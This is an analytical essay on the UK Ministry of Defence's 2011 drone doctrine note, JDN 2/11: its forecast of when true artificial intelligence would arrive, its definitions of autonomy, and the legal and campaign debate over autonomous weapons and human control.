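# UK Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 and its estimate of when true artificial intelligence would arrive

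## What the doctrine note said about artificial intelligence

Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 (JDN 2/11), *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, is a paper on military drones that the UK Ministry of Defence issued on 30 March 2011. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), the ministry's think tank at Shrivenham, wrote it. Most of the text covers the aircraft themselves, including their cost, classification and engines, and how they might one day share airspace with airliners. In a chapter on law and ethics, JDN 2/11 reports a consensus that artificial intelligence was more than five and less than fifteen years away, which means between 30 March 2016 and 30 March 2026.

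Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 discussed artificial intelligence because a drone that chose its own targets would have to obey the law of armed conflict, the international law on the conduct of war. According to the note, such a drone would need some form of artificial intelligence to do so in most settings. The note's estimate of when true artificial intelligence would arrive is one of several remarks it makes on timing, and not all of them are easy to reconcile.

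### Origin and status

By 2011 British forces had flown drones over Iraq and Afghanistan for several years, but they had bought or leased every system in use through a fast-track procedure for urgent wartime needs. The Royal Air Force had five armed Reapers, and the Prime Minister had confirmed in December 2010 that the number would rise to ten. Nobody had decided what would happen to such aircraft after Afghanistan, or who would set policy for them across the three services. DCDC wrote the note to start discussion of these questions, looking as far ahead as 2030. The note also replaced the ministry's narrower *Unmanned aircraft systems phraseology* (May 2010), which set out terms and categories.

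A joint doctrine note ranks below the ministry's endorsed doctrine, which appears in Joint Doctrine Publications after rigorous staffing and formal external approval. When the need is urgent, DCDC issues a note without much of that process so that it comes out in time. It may also issue one just to put some "doctrinal markers in the sand" for others to debate.

The preface reports broad agreement among contributors but adds that the text "does not describe a position of consensus". The people listed as consulted were all inside defence, and included warfare centres, central staff, drone operators and the Military Aviation Authority. The note's intended life was "of the order of 18 months", to about the end of September 2012, and events were expected to overtake much of its detail by then, yet it contained a forecast reaching to 2026. The ministry's web page for the note, *The UK approach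 to unmanned aircraft systems (JDN 2/11)* (2011), now lists it as withdrawn and replaced by a full doctrine publication.

In an early review for the journal *Air Power Review*, the retired group captain Ian Shields highly recommended *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11* but did not comment on its artificial intelligence estimate. He thought the note's short life was an advantage because a note can include material that will date quickly, which formal doctrine cannot. He considered the chapter on law and ethics in many ways the most contentious, and credited DCDC's own legal team with enriching it. He called the science chapter well researched. He criticised the order of the chapters and the lack of separate treatment for land, sea and air.

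### The statements on timing

The note has five remarks that bear on when machines might reach human-like judgement, or act on it:

| Paragraph | Subject | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 311 | Drones that independently find and attack mobile targets, with proper discrimination | "probably not much before 2030" |
| 508 | Artificial intelligence, "as opposed to complex and clever automated systems" | "more than 5 years and less than 15 years" away by consensus; a few outliers put it much later |
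| 612 | Early breakthroughs in self-aware autonomous systems, from the civilian sector | "probably within the next 2 epochs" |
| 612, footnote 9 | Machine intelligence of a kind different from ours | Already here, on "some argument" |
| 623 | "True artificial intelligence" | "unlikely before the next 2 epochs" |

The best-known paragraph of Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 is paragraph 508, which estimates when true artificial intelligence will arrive. The note had just argued that telling military targets from civilians, and weighing civilian harm against military gain, involve ambiguity that machines handle badly. A machine that could do these things would probably need "some form of artificial intelligence". The note says that estimates of when this will arrive "vary", and that the consensus "seems to lie" between five and fifteen years. It does not define artificial intelligence at this point,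 except by contrast with clever automation.

Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 defines true artificial intelligence a chapter later, in paragraph 623, as a machine with "a similar or greater capacity to think like a human". It calls this a "complete game changer" for all of modern life but gives no range of years. The five-to-fifteen-year range comes from a different paragraph, so the claim that the ministry expected true artificial intelligence within fifteen years combines two separate passages. This is partly understandable, since paragraph 508 refers readers to Chapter 6, which contains paragraph 623, for more on artificial intelligence. But "some form of artificial intelligence" good enough to distinguish combatants from bystanders could be much less capable than a machine that thinks like a person.

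Paragraph 623 falls under a heading on "Black Swans", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that lie outside regular expectations. Chapter 5 gives a consensus date for artificial intelligence, but Chapter 6 treats it as a possible surprise whose development is "uncertain". Perhaps different people drafted the two chapters. The note doesn't name an author and gives only the title of DCDC's Assistant Head, Air and Space.

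Paragraph 612 is harder to interpret. In the note, an automated system follows preset rules, while an autonomous one understands its commander's intent and chooses its own course of action. The note predicts that automated systems will become broadly as capable as self-aware autonomous ones while being easier to certify and operate. It adds that "for the latter", any early breakthroughs would likely come from the civilian sector. Going by the grammar, "the latter" refers to the self-aware systems. The word "any" leaves open whether there would be breakthroughs at all.

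The footnote to that sentence cites research in Japan on care systems for the elderly as an example of civilian work. It also gives the argument that machine intelligence had already arrived but few people had recognised it because it differed from human intelligence. Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 neither endorses nor rebuts this argument. The argument fails under the definition in paragraph 623, which excludes any machine that does not think like a human, however well it performs. It is less clear whether it fails under the looser usage in paragraph 508.

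Paragraph 311 gives a date of about 2030, some four years after the estimated window for true artificial intelligence closes. I don't think the two estimates conflict, because Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 warned in paragraph 508 that testing and certifying such a system would be slow and extremely expensive. One would therefore expect a lag between the invention and a usable weapon.

### What "the next 2 epochs" could mean

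Ministry planners count time in five-year epochs, and a footnote to the preface defines Epoch 1 as 2011 to 2015. Epoch 2 is therefore 2016 to 2020, and Epoch 3 is 2021 to 2025. The note was written in the first months of Epoch 1, so "the next 2 epochs" can be read in two ways.

Suppose Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 means the two epochs after the current one, 2016 to 2025. Under paragraph 612, early breakthroughs would then probably arrive in those ten years, and under paragraph 623, true artificial intelligence would be unlikely before 2016. Paragraph 508 gives almost the same decade, March 2016 to March 2026, so the three paragraphs agree to within a few months.

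If the phrase includes the epoch in which the note was written, it covers 2011 to 2020. True artificial intelligence can hardly be "unlikely before" a period that has already started, so paragraph 623 has to mean before the period ends, which makes 2021 the earliest likely date. But according to paragraph 612, breakthroughs would probably come by the end of 2020. The two paragraphs then conflict, and the range in paragraph 508 includes dates on both sides of the end of 2020.

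The note's use of the phrase elsewhere favours the second interpretation. Paragraph 422 expected drones to complement the Royal Navy's manned helicopters, not replace them, "over the next 2 epochs", and paragraph 620 expected manned aircraft to dominate air-to-air combat for at least "the next 3 epochs". Both forecasts plainly start from 2011, since it would be strange for the helicopter forecast to start in 2016 and leave out the years before. However, the word "before" in paragraph 623 has its ordinary meaning only under the first interpretation. The note may not use the phrase consistently.

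An early breakthrough in autonomous systems could come some years before a machine that thinks like a human, so even the second interpretation does not lead to a direct contradiction.

### Whether there was a consensus

Paragraph 508 has no footnote for its estimate and states no source for the consensus. The nearest candidate is a paper cited in paragraph 502, *Requirements for Autonomous Unmanned Air Systems set by Legal Issues*, by Tony Gillespie and Robin West of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The note cites it for a fuller discussion of the law on existing and planned systems, and does not connect it with the date.

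Surveys of expert opinion already existed. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities rather than skill at one task. Their paper appeared in January 2011, two months before the note, and they had published a popular summary a year earlier. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a page by a group that collects such forecasts, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a machine passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The paper reported that the experts "strongly disagree" on the timing of key milestones.

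Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel noted in their popular summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), that all but four of the group were actively engaged in AI research. AI Impacts considers people at such a conference probably highly selected for optimism about when human-level AI will arrive.

The second survey, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), polled attendees at a conference on machine intelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 January 2011, ten weeks before the note. It got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41 per cent. It asked about a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those needing scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, which is fairly close to the note's true artificial intelligence. The median respondent gave such a machine a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2028,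 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2150. The earliest year that anyone gave for an even chance was 2030, after the end of the note's window.

DCDC could not have read those results, since Sandberg did not announce them until 21 April, in a blog post called *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011). Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the informal poll of a self-selected group "with a large grain of salt". The poll is useful here as a sample of what interested people thought that winter.

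Older polls support the same conclusion. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists several, including a 2005 survey by Bainbridge of contributors to reports on emerging technology, a 2006 poll at the AI@50 conference and an online poll that the entrepreneur Bruce Klein ran in 2007. The comparison is rough because these three polls asked for a date without a probability, and the definitions of human-level AI differ.

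| Year | Survey | Respondents | Median date for human-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | Bainbridge | 26 | 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50 | not listed | more than 50 years away |
| 2007 | Klein | 888 | 2030 to 2050 |
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | 21 | 2040 (even chance, Turing test) |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | 2050 (even chance) |

None of the medians falls between 2016 and 2026. According to Goertzel and colleagues, 41 per cent of those polled at AI@50 thought computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41 per cent answered "never". The late dates that the note treated as outliers were in the middle of the distribution in these polls.

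The best evidence for an earlier date comes from the enthusiasts. In a 2010 blog post also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, one of the AGI-09 respondents read the survey's chart as showing that 42 per cent, or eight or nine people, expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years, which runs to 2029. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018) describes a later poll of 60 respondents from the 2011 conference in the same series, nearly half of whom expected artificial general intelligence before 2030. So a five-to-fifteen-year forecast was a respectable minority opinion among people trying to build such machines, but not a consensus.

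Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 may have meant something weaker by "true artificial intelligence" than the survey questions did, or it may have reported the mood among the defence staff consulted for it. The note does not make clear which. Median respondents in the two probability surveys gave only a one-in-ten chance by about the same time: by 2020 at AGI-09 and by 2028, just past the note's window, at Oxford.

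## Why the date mattered to the law and ethics of autonomous weapons

The estimate of five to fifteen years mattered in the UK Ministry of Defence's note because DCDC attached a legal conclusion to it, that people would probably have to stay involved in most armed drone missions until artificial intelligence arrived. DCDC's reasoning starts from two definitions that set a much higher standard for autonomy than drone manufacturers did.

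### Automated and autonomous systems

Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 defines an automated system in paragraph 205 as one that follows preset rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system combines an understanding of "higher level intent and direction" with its perception of its surroundings, and chooses among several courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight, although a human may still supervise it. DCDC expected an autonomous system's overall activity to be predictable but accepted that its individual actions might not be.

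Paragraph 206 adds that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must reach "the same level of situational understanding as a human". Nobody could build such a machine in 2011, so DCDC concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous. It expected people to call aircraft with very complex control rules autonomous, but wanted readers to keep calling them automated as long as they followed rules and lacked a human grasp of the situation.

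Under these definitions, a drone that took off, found a tank, destroyed it and landed without human intervention could still be only "fully automated". Many other definitions depend only on what the machine does. According to Article 36 (2023), a British group that campaigns on weapons law, a later American paper that the UK supported treated a weapon as autonomous if it, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets" without further help from an operator.

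The two definitions also leave a gap. A machine that learns from examples may follow no rules that anyone could write down and use to predict its behaviour, yet fall far short of human understanding. It would then be neither automated nor autonomous. Wing Commander Guy Edwards described a similar problem in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems* (2013), written while he worked at DCDC. He discussed software made of many interacting agents, which might produce unpredictable combined output and learn from the results of its actions. He found "no easily definable point" at which such a system became semi-autonomous. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory later used a definition that covers the gap. According to POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), it requires a system to use AI to determine its own course of action and does not mention human-level understanding.

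### The legal argument

The law of armed conflict applies to a drone in two ways. Weapons law determines whether the weapon and its general uses are lawful, and targeting law determines whether a particular use on a given mission is lawful. States that have signed the Geneva treaties must review every new weapon, and in the UK DCDC's legal team does these reviews. DCDC's reading of the law therefore carried more weight than the modest status of a doctrine note suggests.

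Paragraphs 503 and 508 of the note contain an argument in five steps:

1. Before an attack, the attacker must verify that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and make sure that civilian losses will not be disproportionate.
2. Distinction and proportionality are both likely to involve ambiguous cases that call for "sophisticated judgement".
3. A machine would probably need "some form of artificial intelligence" to make such judgements.
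4. By consensus, artificial intelligence is still some years away.
5. Until it arrives, humans will probably have to intervene at key stages of any mission that involves weapons, apart from "some niche tasks".

Several of the steps contain the word "likely". The conclusion is a forecast of what will be needed in practice, and DCDC did not say that the law requires a human as such.

Paragraph 507 gives the example of an aircraft that patrols an area looking for a particular type of target and reports to a supervisor when it finds one. The supervisor considers the information and orders an attack. DCDC saw no legal difference between this and an attack by a manned aircraft, as long as the supervisor believed, based on the information available, that the attack complied with the law and the rules of engagement.

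DCDC called it "only a small technical step" to remove the supervisor and let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors or shared information. It said this would be "entirely legal", provided someone could show that the controlling system appropriately assessed military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and that the attack satisfied the rules of engagement.

Between the two versions, the legal test changes from what a person believes about one attack to what someone can prove about a control system. Suppose the aircraft is looking for missile launchers and finds one parked beside a clinic. Besides correctly recognising the launcher, the software must estimate how many people are in the clinic and weigh the likely harm to them against the value of destroying that launcher on that day. Connecting the sensor to the trigger may well be a small step, but nearly all the difficulty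 lies in meeting DCDC's condition.

DCDC expected engineers to treat the law like any other specification. Under paragraph 505, the legal framework "would simply form a list of capability requirements" alongside the technical and operational ones. Gillespie and West, the government scientists whose paper the note cites on the law, had a similar view. Drone Wars UK's *Drone Laws* (2011) quotes their view that humans suit qualitative decisions and machines quantitative ones, so the next step was to turn qualitative criteria into quantitative ones. They wanted to identify which authorised decision-makers in the chain of command could be non-human, but they also said that a fully autonomous armed system might never be acceptable.

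### Exceptions and present policy

Some weapons already fired without a human decision on each shot. The note gives the examples of Phalanx and C-RAM, automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. British forces were relying on such defences in Afghanistan. DCDC argued that a person could not react in time, and that the damage likely if the guns were not in automatic mode would justify any collateral damage they were expected to cause. Paragraph 504 correctly calls these guns "fully automated", but paragraph 520 cites C-RAM as an example of "autonomous weapon systems", contrary to the note's own definition.

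The other exception is for surroundings with little clutter and easily distinguished targets, where "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now". DCDC thought that data from Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, and ALARM, a missile that homes in on radar, would apply directly. It doubted that this would help much with the drones it expected to need, which would fly long missions over crowded cities and coasts.

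Paragraph 508 ends by stating that the ministry "currently has no intention" of building weapons that need no human intervention between the order and the attack, though it wanted more automation wherever that would improve performance. This statement of policy is separate from the legal argument, and the word "currently" left room for the policy to change. The date mattered because, if artificial intelligence arrived between 2016 and 2026 and could make the required judgements, the main legal obstacle that DCDC had identified would disappear. Policy would then be the main reason to keep a human involved, alongside the cost of testing and a difficulty over responsibility.

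### Who would be responsible

Under paragraph 510 of the note, legal responsibility for a military activity "remains with the last person to issue the command" authorising it. DCDC recognised that this rule assumes a system will behave predictably after receiving its orders, and expected predictability to fall as missions and environments became more complex. The person responsible would therefore have to supervise long missions in complex settings throughout, which would require a two-way, though not necessarily continuous, data link to the aircraft. A complex weapon would probably also need to log its decisions for any later inquiry.

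Artificial intelligence might solve the problem of judgement without removing the need for a human. Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 defines an autonomous system as one whose individual actions may be unpredictable, and that unpredictability would make it harder to assign responsibility for what the system does. Paragraph 510 would still call for a supervisor, although that person might only monitor the mission and need not approve each shot.

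DCDC considered that designers would have met their responsibilities once the aviation authorities had certified the aircraft. But it also explained that this certification covers the safety of the aircraft itself, such as whether releasing a weapon damages it, and not how the weapon is used. Certification therefore does not show whether the targeting software can distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

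### The ethical arguments

Much of the note's ethical discussion applies to any drone, including those that a pilot flies from the ground. If leaders no longer risk their own troops, they may go to war sooner. DCDC doubted that the United States would have used as much force in Pakistan and Yemen without unmanned aircraft. It also warned that insurgents could portray the West as "a cowardly bully" who kills from a safe distance. But commanders have a moral duty to reduce loss of life on both sides, and drones keep aircrew out of danger. An operator who can watch a target for hours from an air-conditioned cabin may also make better decisions than a pilot under fire.

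Group Captain Clive Blount argued more strongly for drones in *War at a Distance*, an article based on research for the note. His reasoning did not depend on when artificial intelligence would arrive. He drew on the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order someone to take unnecessary lethal risks without a strong countervailing reason. Blount thought it relatively straightforward to argue that using drones was morally obligatory, as long as the aircraft were legal and their crews followed clear targeting criteria. He then asked whether the wish to keep the moral high ground might be a strong enough reason to risk lives.

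In paragraphs 520 and 521, DCDC discussed machines that choose targets. It argued that a school bus and a tank are the same to a robot, "merely algorithms in a programme", and that a robot does not know why it is attacking, cannot imagine the consequences and cannot take responsibility for them. But a robot also cannot hate, and anger cannot drive it to a massacre like the one American troops carried out at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968. DCDC inferred that "in theory" autonomy should make war more ethical and more lawful. It left open whether a programmer would be guilty of a war crime if a system error led to an illegal act, and where the intent required for a crime would be found.

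The arguments that a robot could mistake a school bus for a tank and that it could not feel anger fit the rule-following machines that the note calls automated, not autonomous systems as Chapter 2 defines them. A machine with human situational understanding could tell a school bus from a tank, and one with a human capacity to think might also feel anger. The ethical questions could therefore arise well before true artificial intelligence does.

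As evidence of how far human soldiers fall short, Edwards cited a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office. It found that 17 per cent of soldiers and marines thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and only 38 per cent of marines and 47 per cent of soldiers thought all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. These figures measure attitudes, not conduct, and do not show that a machine would do better, but they suggest that the average soldier is a poor standard for lawful behaviour.

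### Whether the legal argument holds

An attack can be lawful without human-level intelligence, as DCDC's exceptions show. Edwards quotes the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher, who argued that a weapon unable to recognise civilians can still be lawful where there are none. Their examples are a tank formation in remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. In these cases, the person who sends the weapon has already distinguished military targets from civilians by choosing the place and time.

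Cities are a harder case. Edwards agreed that algorithms alone could hardly settle whether civilian losses would be excessive, but he thought programmers and lawyers might codify limits even stricter than current law. A rule could, for example, forbid a weapon to fire at a given class of target if it calculated that civilian harm would exceed a fixed level. People would then judge proportionality beforehand, with a margin for error. This could work where a target's military value is stable, but less well on a long mission in which the situation changes. DCDC was probably right that drones over crowded cities would need some form of artificial intelligence, but it gave no reason to think they would need to think like humans. In paragraph 612 it expected automated systems to become broadly as capable as self-aware ones.

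Human-level intelligence would not be sufficient either, since the soldiers who killed civilians at My Lai had it. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) raises a deeper objection to the idea that proportionality is a problem for a machine to "solve". No formula can determine how much civilian harm is too much, and the law develops as people argue over that question, make choices and answer for them. In the group's view, the law draws its force from moral agents who are free to break it but choose to comply, and nobody is likely to want a weapon with that freedom. If this is right, no advance in artificial intelligence could make a machine's decision an adequate substitute for a person's. But Article 36 conceded that existing rules did not explicitly prohibit fully autonomous weapons or require meaningful human control over each attack. Its argument is stronger as a case for changing the law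 than as a reading of the law that DCDC had to apply.

The definitions also draw attention away from capable weapons that merely follow rules. Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a House of Lords committee that the strict British definition seemed to cover only systems controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI, whereas broader definitions included weapons that already existed. Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, said the British definition set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness spoke of "dumb autonomy" and suggested that even a land mine might count as autonomous. The government has since dropped the wording about higher-level intent, according to Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*.

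The ministry's 2011 policy statement covered automated weapons as well as autonomous ones because it referred to human intervention. Under the legal argument, however, a rule-following aircraft could lawfully fire by itself if engineers could show that it met the conditions in paragraph 507, whether or not true artificial intelligence had arrived.

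## How campaigners used the note and how the government answered

The estimate drew little notice when the ministry published the note. The first outside readers focused on a passage about firing without human approval and on a reference to the film *The Terminator*. Campaigners took up the estimate in November 2012, when they began pressing for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### The first reactions, April 2011

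Drone Wars UK published the earliest detailed response, *New MoD document recognises legal, ethical and moral issues*, in April 2011. The group welcomed the note for taking the moral and legal questions seriously. Its greatest concern was paragraph 507, in which DCDC argued that an aircraft could lawfully fire "without recourse to higher, human authority" if its control system assessed the law properly. The group wanted the ministry to rule this out explicitly.

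Drone Wars UK also quoted the estimate, including the remark about outliers, but did not base an argument on the date. It was more interested in why DCDC had set such a high standard for autonomy. It guessed that public perception was part of the reason, but accepted that the distinction also had legal and moral consequences.

Common Dreams' *The Terminators* reprints Richard Norton-Taylor's Guardian story about the note. He began with the danger that armed robots would make war more likely, then reported a warning of an "incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality". The phrase comes from a question at the end of paragraph 521 of the Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), in which DCDC asked whether there was still time to debate and make policy, or whether the "technological genie" was already out of the bottle. It is fair to call this a warning, since the same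 sentence begins by saying that time may be running out, but DCDC did not predict that outcome. Norton-Taylor did not mention the note's estimate of when true artificial intelligence would arrive.

Both accounts cited a remark in paragraph 520 that the law had until then required a human in the loop, but that this requirement was weakening. The remark is hard to reconcile with paragraph 507, where DCDC treated the human as dispensable if the machine could make the legal assessments. A critic could therefore cite the note as evidence either that the law required a human or that the ministry thought it did not.

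### *Losing Humanity* and the estimate

In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report defines these as weapons that "could select and engage targets without human intervention". The definition also covers weapons with a human supervisor if the supervision is too limited to matter.

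Human Rights Watch cited the estimate in a passage on how soon such weapons might exist. It wrote that the ministry had estimated that artificial intelligence was 5 to 15 years away and that "fully autonomous swarms" might be ready in 2025. DCDC had reported a consensus without making its own forecast. Human Rights Watch also left out the far later outliers, although it said in the next sentence that other experts thought human-level intelligence for weapons was much further off and that many thought it impossible. The passage gives a reasonable idea of the spread of opinion but overstates the ministry's commitment to the estimate.

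The swarms come from Figure 6.3 in the note's science chapter, which plots ten levels of autonomy, from "remotely guided" to "fully autonomous swarms", against time. The US Air Force Research Laboratory devised the scale, and DCDC warned in a footnote that it "uses a different definition of autonomy" from the rest of the note. Most of the upper levels concern how well a group of aircraft can coordinate, replan and pursue shared goals. A swarm could reach level ten without the human-like understanding that DCDC required of an autonomous system, in which case DCDC would have called it automated. Human Rights Watch left out the warning and put the two dates in one sentence, as if they were forecasts of the same technology.

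DCDC had estimated the arrival of the artificial intelligence that a drone would probably need to obey the law in cluttered surroundings. The larger mismatch is that Human Rights Watch used this estimate as evidence of when militaries could build weapons that fire by themselves, which is much easier, as its own examples show. South Korea was testing a sentry gun on its northern border that needed a human command to fire, but an engineering magazine had reported that it also had an automatic mode.

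A later chapter of *Losing Humanity* combines paragraphs 508 and 623, which makes the five-to-fifteen-year range look like a forecast of when machines will think like people.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield who reviewed the report's technical content, objected to the estimate for another reason. Footnote 18 records his view that it was misleading as expressed, because the field of artificial intelligence had developed decades earlier. Human Rights Watch replied in the same footnote that the government "seemed to be referencing robots with full autonomy". Sharkey's objection is a good one, because an estimate of when artificial intelligence "will be achieved" needs to specify which kind, and paragraph 508 doesn't specify one. The reply only replaces one undefined term with another that the two organisations used differently.

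### What the date did for the case for a ban

In the summary of its report, Human Rights Watch cited some military and robotics experts who expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, or between about 2032 and 2042. It put the shorter British estimate in the first chapter as supporting detail, next to a US Air Force prediction that by 2030 humans would be the weakest component in many systems.

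Campaigners used both sets of dates to argue that governments should act soon. Human Rights Watch argued that states find it harder to give up a weapon once they have invested in it, so a ban had to come before that investment. To support this, it also quoted DCDC's admission that "some considerable work will be required" to show how independent systems would operate legally.

The legal case did not depend on when true AI would arrive. Human Rights Watch considered two ways of making a robot obey the law. One was the "ethical governor" of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, software that would check a proposed attack against a set of prohibitions and then use an algorithm to weigh civilian harm against military need. The other was "strong AI", a machine with general human powers of thought, and here Human Rights Watch cited the note. It concluded that neither would be enough, because even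 a weapon with human-like cognition would lack emotion, compassion and "the ability to understand humans". In its best-known example, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and their game, but a robot might see two armed people and a third running towards it.

If this argument is right, it makes no difference whether artificial intelligence arrives in 2016, in 2026 or never. But the argument is weak under the note's own definition of artificial intelligence, because a machine that thought like a human could presumably work out what the mother was doing, even if it felt nothing for her. Human Rights Watch assumed that understanding people requires sharing their emotions, and offered little support for this. Its argument about accountability is stronger. A court cannot usefully punish a robot, however intelligent,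 and it may be unfair to punish a commander or programmer for an attack that neither chose.

Within two weeks, Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution attacked the legal case in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (Wittes, 2012), arguing that a complete ban would lock in today's level of human error. He wrote that a ban could be justified only if robots were certain to do worse than people in every setting, and he saw no basis for that certainty. A robot that always misread the mother with the two children might still hunt enemy submarines with almost no risk to civilians, since hardly any civilian vessels resemble them. He also pointed to a factory robot that sorted coloured pills faster and more accurately than anyone could, and asked whether machines might tell uniformed enemies from civilians in the same way "a few decades from now—or even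 sooner".

Wittes did not contest the dates or argue for building such weapons, and he said he was agnostic about whether the weapons would protect civilians better. His argument requires only that a machine beat a person at some narrow task, and DCDC had already allowed for "niche tasks" of that kind. It is a strong objection to a ban that covers every setting, but his post does not address who answers for a mistake. His comparison with pills also leaves out the possibility that people will disguise themselves.

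### Article 36 and meaningful human control

Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012, eight months before *Losing Humanity*, and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It also cited the estimate in its April 2013 paper on British policy, where it wrote that the ministry believed the artificial intelligence needed to "solve" the legal problems would likely be available in "less than 15 years". This omits the lower bound and the outliers, and again presents a reported consensus as the ministry's belief. But the paper is clearer than *Losing Humanity* about what the estimate referred to, which was a machine able to handle distinction and proportionality.

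Article 36 thought another sentence in the note was "perhaps more important". In it, DCDC said that some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were easy to distinguish. Ship-mounted anti-missile guns and some sensor-fuzed munitions worked this way, and a person kept control by knowing what the sensor responded to and limiting where and for how long it operated. DCDC gave no guidance on how narrow those limits had to be. Article 36 feared that each new weapon would have slightly looser limits than the last, which would require no breakthrough in artificial intelligence.

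Article 36 complained mainly that British policy was ambiguous. Lord Astor, a defence minister, had told the Lords in March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control", but paragraph 507 of the note described an attack without human authorisation that would be entirely legal. Article 36 proposed to remove the ambiguity by requiring "meaningful human control" over each attack. The operator would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, and would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who planned and launched it would be accountable for the outcome.

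The government also faced a dilemma. If ministers thought fully autonomous weapons were already unlawful, they should support a treaty confirming that. If they thought the weapons could be lawful, a treaty was even more necessary, because their promise of human control had no legal backing.

### The government's case in 2013

The government gave its fullest early answer on 17 June 2013, in a Commons debate secured by the Labour MP Nia Griffith. Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, had just asked every state to adopt a national moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. Griffith said Britain had been the only state to oppose this in Geneva, and asked why.

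Alistair Burt, the Foreign Office minister who replied, began by saying that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that such systems were not likely to exist "for many years, if at all" (Hansard 2013). He did not refer to the 2011 estimate. His "many years" is compatible with the later part of DCDC's range, which ended almost thirteen years later, but "if at all" expresses a doubt that paragraph 508 had attributed only to a few outliers.

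Burt argued against a moratorium on the grounds that Britain already had a restrictive policy and did not need to formalise it. He said the Geneva Conventions and their protocols were robust enough to govern any weapon, whatever its level of autonomy, and legal reviews would stop one that could not comply. He disputed that Britain was isolated, since many states had expressed no view and he considered the French and American positions very similar to his own. He also argued that it would be wrong to deny British forces "legitimate and effective capabilities", because nobody could predict how the technology would develop. The government therefore reserved the right to develop and use new technology within the law.

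Two of Burt's statements are hard to reconcile. When Griffith said robots might never be able to meet the requirements of the law, Burt answered that she was "absolutely correct; they will not". Yet he also described British policy as more restrictive than the law, which is possible only if the law would permit some of these weapons. The most likely explanation is DCDC's 2011 position that the law forbids autonomous weapons that cannot comply with it and allows any that can. On that reading, it matters a good deal when machines become able to comply, and a government that reserves its rights has reason to monitor when that might happen.

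Burt also had trouble with the definition. He accepted Griffith's definition, which covered any weapon that could select and engage targets by itself once activated. Paul Flynn, another Labour MP, asked how this differed from naval weapons already in service that worked automatically after someone had set their parameters. Burt replied that setting the parameters was "the human element". His answer left open how tight the parameters had to be, since somebody would set limits of some sort for any autonomous weapon, as Article 36 had pointed out two months earlier.

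### The 2017 doctrine drops the date

In August 2017, DCDC replaced the note with the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2). The new publication keeps the demanding definition of an autonomous system, including the phrase about understanding higher-level intent, but its terminology chapter no longer states that such systems would in effect be self-aware. DCDC said the British definitions mattered because ministers' policy and the British reading of international law relied on them.

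The chapters on terminology and law contain no date for the arrival of artificial intelligence. In the terminology chapter, DCDC repeated Burt's sentence word for word, including "for many years, if at all". In the law chapter, it judged fully autonomous weapons "unlikely in the near future". The period in which the 2011 note had estimated that artificial intelligence would arrive had begun more than a year earlier. DCDC did not say that the estimate had been wrong. It had removed the note's conceptual material from what was now a doctrine publication, and planned to put some of it in a separate paper on the future force.

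DCDC also changed the paragraph that had alarmed Drone Wars UK. It kept the example of the patrolling aircraft and its supervisor, but replaced the statement that firing without the supervisor's order would be a "small technical step" with one that Britain needed more automation, not autonomy. It added that commanders and politicians were "highly unlikely to want" fully autonomous weapons, because these would limit their choices. The 2011 text had placed responsibility on the last person to give the order, and DCDC now said it could also lie with the government and the chain of command.

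These changes made British doctrine more consistent with what ministers had been telling Parliament. DCDC also removed the reasoning that had made the date important, without saying whether it still thought that reasoning sound. In the 2017 text, DCDC complained of "inaccurate reporting and misleading debate" about the words "automated" and "autonomous", but it had helped cause the confusion by using them in a sense few others shared.

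### From a strict definition to none

In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found the British definition clearly out of step with those of most other governments, and said this limited the country's part in international debate. It asked the ministry to adopt a definition closer to common usage. The government replied that it had no plans to change its definition.

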